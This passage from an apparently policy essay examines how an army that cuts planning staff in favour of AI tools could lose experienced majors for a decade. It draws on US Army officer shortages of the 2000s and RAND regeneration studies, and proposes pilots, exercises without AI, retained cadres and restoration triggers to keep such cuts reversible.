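For ten years after the cut began, the number of majors would stay normal. Then the branch would get half the usual number of new majors for four years. The total would stay below normal for nine years, because the smaller groups would take time to pass through the rank. At its lowest, the total would be a third below normal.

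Extra recruiting helps only after another ten years. If the branch took in 150 lieutenants a year from 2031, it would be back to 240 majors by 2043 instead of 2046, but the shortage in 2040 would be just as large.

The Army has not cut its intake of lieutenants because of AI. A similar gap could still form if the army removed the junior staff posts in which officers learn to plan. Personnel records would still show 240 majors, and the army might not discover that a third of them had never planned without software until it asked them to.

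Learning to plan might not require the full ten years of the current career path, since young officers spend much of that time leading small units. An army might be able to fit the same amount of planning practice into two or three years of intensive exercises, and software could supply the opponents and scenarios. But the army would have to build and test this new training system before relying on it. A fast course also can't give an officer the contacts and reputation that help her get a commander to listen.

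### The shortage of majors in the 2000s

Something similar happened to the US Army after the Cold War. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2006 paper *Army Officer Shortages*, the Army expected to be nearly 3,000 officers short in fiscal 2007. The gaps were worst among senior captains and majors with 11 to 17 years' experience, who would have joined between about 1990 and 1996. HeraldNet's *The Army is facing an acute shortage of officers* cited an earlier Army forecast that put the shortage at 3,500.

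The Honolulu Advertiser reported in March 2007 that GAO had traced the shortage of officers to Pentagon decisions about ten years earlier to commission fewer of them. An Army spokesman told the newspaper that the service would still be short of majors for several years, even though officers were staying at historically high rates.

Low intake was only part of the cause of the shortage. The most important reason, according to Government Executive's *Looking for Leaders* (2007), was that the Army was also reorganising around smaller, more independent brigades, which needed about 7,000 more captains and majors. The case is still relevant to a headquarters that relies on AI, because a software failure would also suddenly raise the demand for planners, while the supply would depend on decisions made a decade earlier.

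The Army filled some of the gap by promoting officers less selectively. Government Executive reported that promotion up to lieutenant colonel was becoming virtually guaranteed, which frustrated junior officers who wanted the system to reward performance. A planning staff could fill its posts with majors again in the same way, but some of them would be officers whom the Army would previously have passed over.

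The chief of the Army Reserve, Lieutenant General James Helmly, estimated that it lacked 5,000 captains and 7,000 other officers. He told a congressional hearing that filling these gaps would take at least four to six years, according to Kennedy, a journalist who covered the shortage at the time. That is less than the ten years needed for a major because captains are more junior.

The Defense Department's acquisition workforce, which buys weapons and manages contracts, is a less exact precedent. The department cut it in the 1990s and rebuilt it after 2008. Most of its members are civilians, whom the department can hire at any grade, so it can be rebuilt faster than lost majors can be replaced. The civilian part of a planning staff could be rebuilt the same way, although new employees would still have to learn how the headquarters works.

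### What RAND found about regrowing an army

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has studied how the whole US Army could grow back after a cut. *Evaluating the Army's Ability to Regenerate* (Nataraj, Markel and colleagues, 2017) examines the Army's expansion after 2001 and models a future one. The results concern soldiers in general rather than planners, but they show what slows an army down when it tries to reverse a cut.

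One of the historical examples that Nataraj and colleagues give resembles the Army's headquarters cuts of 2025. The Army wanted more soldiers in fighting units and assumed that recruiting would stay easy, so between fiscal 2002 and 2004 it reduced its recruiters from 6,367 to 5,109. In February 2004 it raised its target to 80,000 recruits a year and had to find more recruiters at short notice. By fiscal 2005 it had 5,953, reversing about two-thirds of the cut within a year, but it still missed that year's target by more than 6,000 recruits. An unpopular war and a strong job market also hurt recruiting, but Nataraj and colleagues think the cut made things worse.

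The job market affected how easily the Army could expand. In January 2004 the Pentagon authorised a temporary increase of 30,000 soldiers, but by fiscal 2006 the Army had grown by only about 6,000. After the financial crisis of 2008 it grew much more easily and reached its next target three years early. An army that needs planners back may have to recruit when companies are hiring and former officers are harder to attract.

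*Assessing the Army's Ability to Regenerate Its Active Component End Strength* (2017) summarises a model of a five-year expansion to the Army's 2009 strength. Starting with 450,000 active soldiers, the Army would need 95,000 more enlisted soldiers. Under average conditions and without lowering its standards, it would be about 15,000 short after five years. Starting with 420,000, it would need 127,000 more and be about 40,000 short, so the deeper cut would leave 31 per cent of the gap unfilled instead of 16.

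The Army could close the gap in both cases by accepting more recruits with weaker qualifications. That may be tolerable for some jobs, but it is a poor way to find reviewers.

The model is optimistic when applied to planners because it leaves out officers and treats enlisted soldiers as interchangeable, as if a radar repairman could join a tank crew without more training. The researchers warn that the Army would need mid-grade officers and sergeants to lead the expansion and that some specialists may be impossible to train quickly.

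They also assume that leaders decide to expand the Army as soon as a war begins. Even then, the first useful increase arrives by the third year. They conclude that the Army probably could not grow in time for a sudden, intense war in the Baltic states or Korea. In such a war, a headquarters would have to rely on the planners it had on the first day and any others it could borrow or recall.

### Faster ways to fill the posts

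Planners who left recently are the best source of quick help, and many of them learned to plan before the software arrived. Some of the civilians who took the Pentagon's resignation offers might return if it asked them, and an army can recall retired officers. But their knowledge of units, weapons and colleagues goes out of date, and some will be ill or in jobs they don't want to leave. An officer who was 45 in 2026 will be 60 in 2041, when the shortage in the earlier illustration is at its worst. So retirees could help rebuild a staff soon after a cut, but fewer would be available when the lack of new majors began to show.

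Reservists are younger and already belong to the force. The Army can call up large numbers of them, as it did in fiscal 2004, when it mobilised an average of more than 122,000 Guard and Reserve soldiers. Nataraj and colleagues found that reserve units needed about three to six months to prepare for Iraq and Afghanistan. A Pentagon policy limited each involuntary call-up to a year, so a reservist who needed three months to prepare would have nine months left to work. At that rate, filling the 12 missing posts in one headquarters for five years would take 80 tours of duty, and filling the 120 missing posts in ten headquarters would take 800.

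In *Right-Sizing the Force*, Rostker (2013), a former Pentagon under secretary for personnel, feared that relying too much on reserves would leave the military unable to meet its own mobilisation goals. He also thought that cuts could upset the balance between junior and senior people.

Contractors can start sooner, and many are former officers. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army relied heavily on them for logistics and security, and used them to replace soldiers in its training organisation. In a planning staff, they could gather information and draft documents, but an officer would still have to issue the orders and take responsibility for them. The Army also needs people to manage the contracts, which is one reason Nataraj and colleagues advised it not to shrink its acquisition workforce along with its combat units.

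The removal of Claude exposed another weakness of this option. The March memo also required companies to stop using Anthropic's products on defence contracts within 180 days. If contractors plan with the same model as the headquarters that hires them, they will lose it at the same time.

An army can also take experienced officers from its schools and training commands. The US Army did this for its headquarters in Iraq, and in 2009 about 10,000 soldiers were working in wartime jobs outside its normal structure. By 2010 the general in charge of Army training, Martin Dempsey, was warning that personnel shortages put his command's core functions at risk. Planners who leave a staff college can strengthen a headquarters within weeks, but the college then has fewer teachers to train new planners.

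Short courses are useful mainly for adding junior staff. The Army's officer candidate school turned recruits and sergeants into lieutenants in 14 weeks, though by 2007 it was close to capacity. A course of similar length could teach captains the seven steps of the planning process. They could then update the map and draft orders by hand while a few experienced planners did the harder work. This would restore basic planning within months, as long as enough experienced planners were left to supervise the captains.

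### Keeping a cut reversible

An army can reduce most of these problems before it cuts anything. According to a 2024 essay in War Room, the US Army has done little in four decades to improve its ability to expand quickly. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has recommended deep cuts to Army headquarters but also wants the Army to practise setting up new units. These recommendations complement each other because an army that has practised expanding can take more risk with cuts.

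Richards and Arrington, writing in War on the Rocks, propose a pilot headquarters, which would confine a mistake to one staff. The army could give it the new structure and tools, keep a conventional headquarters for comparison, and test both on the same problems, with the software on and off. Officers removed from the pilot staff could work nearby for a year or two in case the pilot failed.

The main drawback of running a pilot first is delay. At the illustrative $250,000 a year per post used earlier, waiting two years before removing the Army's 2,000 posts would have given up about $1 billion in savings, a large loss if the posts were unnecessary. It would make sense to run a pilot where the case for a cut depends on AI, and to cut obvious duplication without one.

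Removing the posts in three equal annual steps would have delayed about $500 million of savings, half as much as the two-year pilot would have. After each step, commanders could have checked whether plans were taking longer or reviewers were missing more errors. But people who expect another round of cuts may leave before it comes, and those with the best prospects elsewhere will often go first. Staged cuts also reveal only problems that appear quickly, and three years is too short to show a shortage of majors that will start in ten years.

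Regular exercises without AI would show whether the reduced staff can still plan by hand. The staff should have to produce a complete plan without borrowing people, while somebody records how long it takes and how good the plan is. If eight planners need 60 hours to write a division's orders and the commander can wait only 24, the headquarters must keep more planners, simplify its plans or accept that it can't work without the software. The exercises would also slow the loss of skill that some studies of doctors suggest comes with relying on AI.

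Two days of exercises without the software each month would take about a tenth of the staff's working time, reducing the savings from AI. Commanders will be tempted to cancel the exercises when they are busy, or to turn the software back on when the work gets slow. Quarterly exercises would take less time and might be enough for experienced planners, but they would give new staff little practice.

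A retained cadre is a small group of experienced planners whom the army keeps beyond its daily needs. Nataraj and colleagues suggest a similar reserve for the whole Army, made up of extra mid-grade leaders who could help it expand. If each of the ten headquarters in the earlier example kept five more planners, it would have 13 of the 20 it needs to work by hand. Reservists and junior officers could fill the other seven places under experienced supervision. The 50 extra posts would cost $12.5 million a year on the same assumption.

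The cadre would be easy to cut at the next budget review, because most of the time its members would appear to have nothing essential to do. They would also lose their skills if they only waited for a crisis. An army could avoid both problems by having them run the exercises without AI, plant errors in practice plans and teach at the staff college for part of the year.

The army could set conditions in advance for restoring the planning posts it cuts. It might restore them if reviewers caught fewer than half of the errors planted to test them, if planning by hand took more than twice the time available, or if the Pentagon withdrew a model and had no certified replacement within 30 days. Leaders who have just announced a cut will be reluctant to admit that it went too far, and a written rule makes it harder to explain away bad results. The army would have to set money aside for this, and a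 badly chosen threshold could lead it to bring back people it doesn't need.

Each trigger would also need a list of people who could fill the restored posts, showing which reservists and former staff have agreed to come and how soon they could start.

At least one trigger for restoring posts should be based on how many lieutenants and captains build an estimate themselves each year. If the army restored junior posts only after exercises without AI went badly, the officers it then began to train would need about ten years to become majors.
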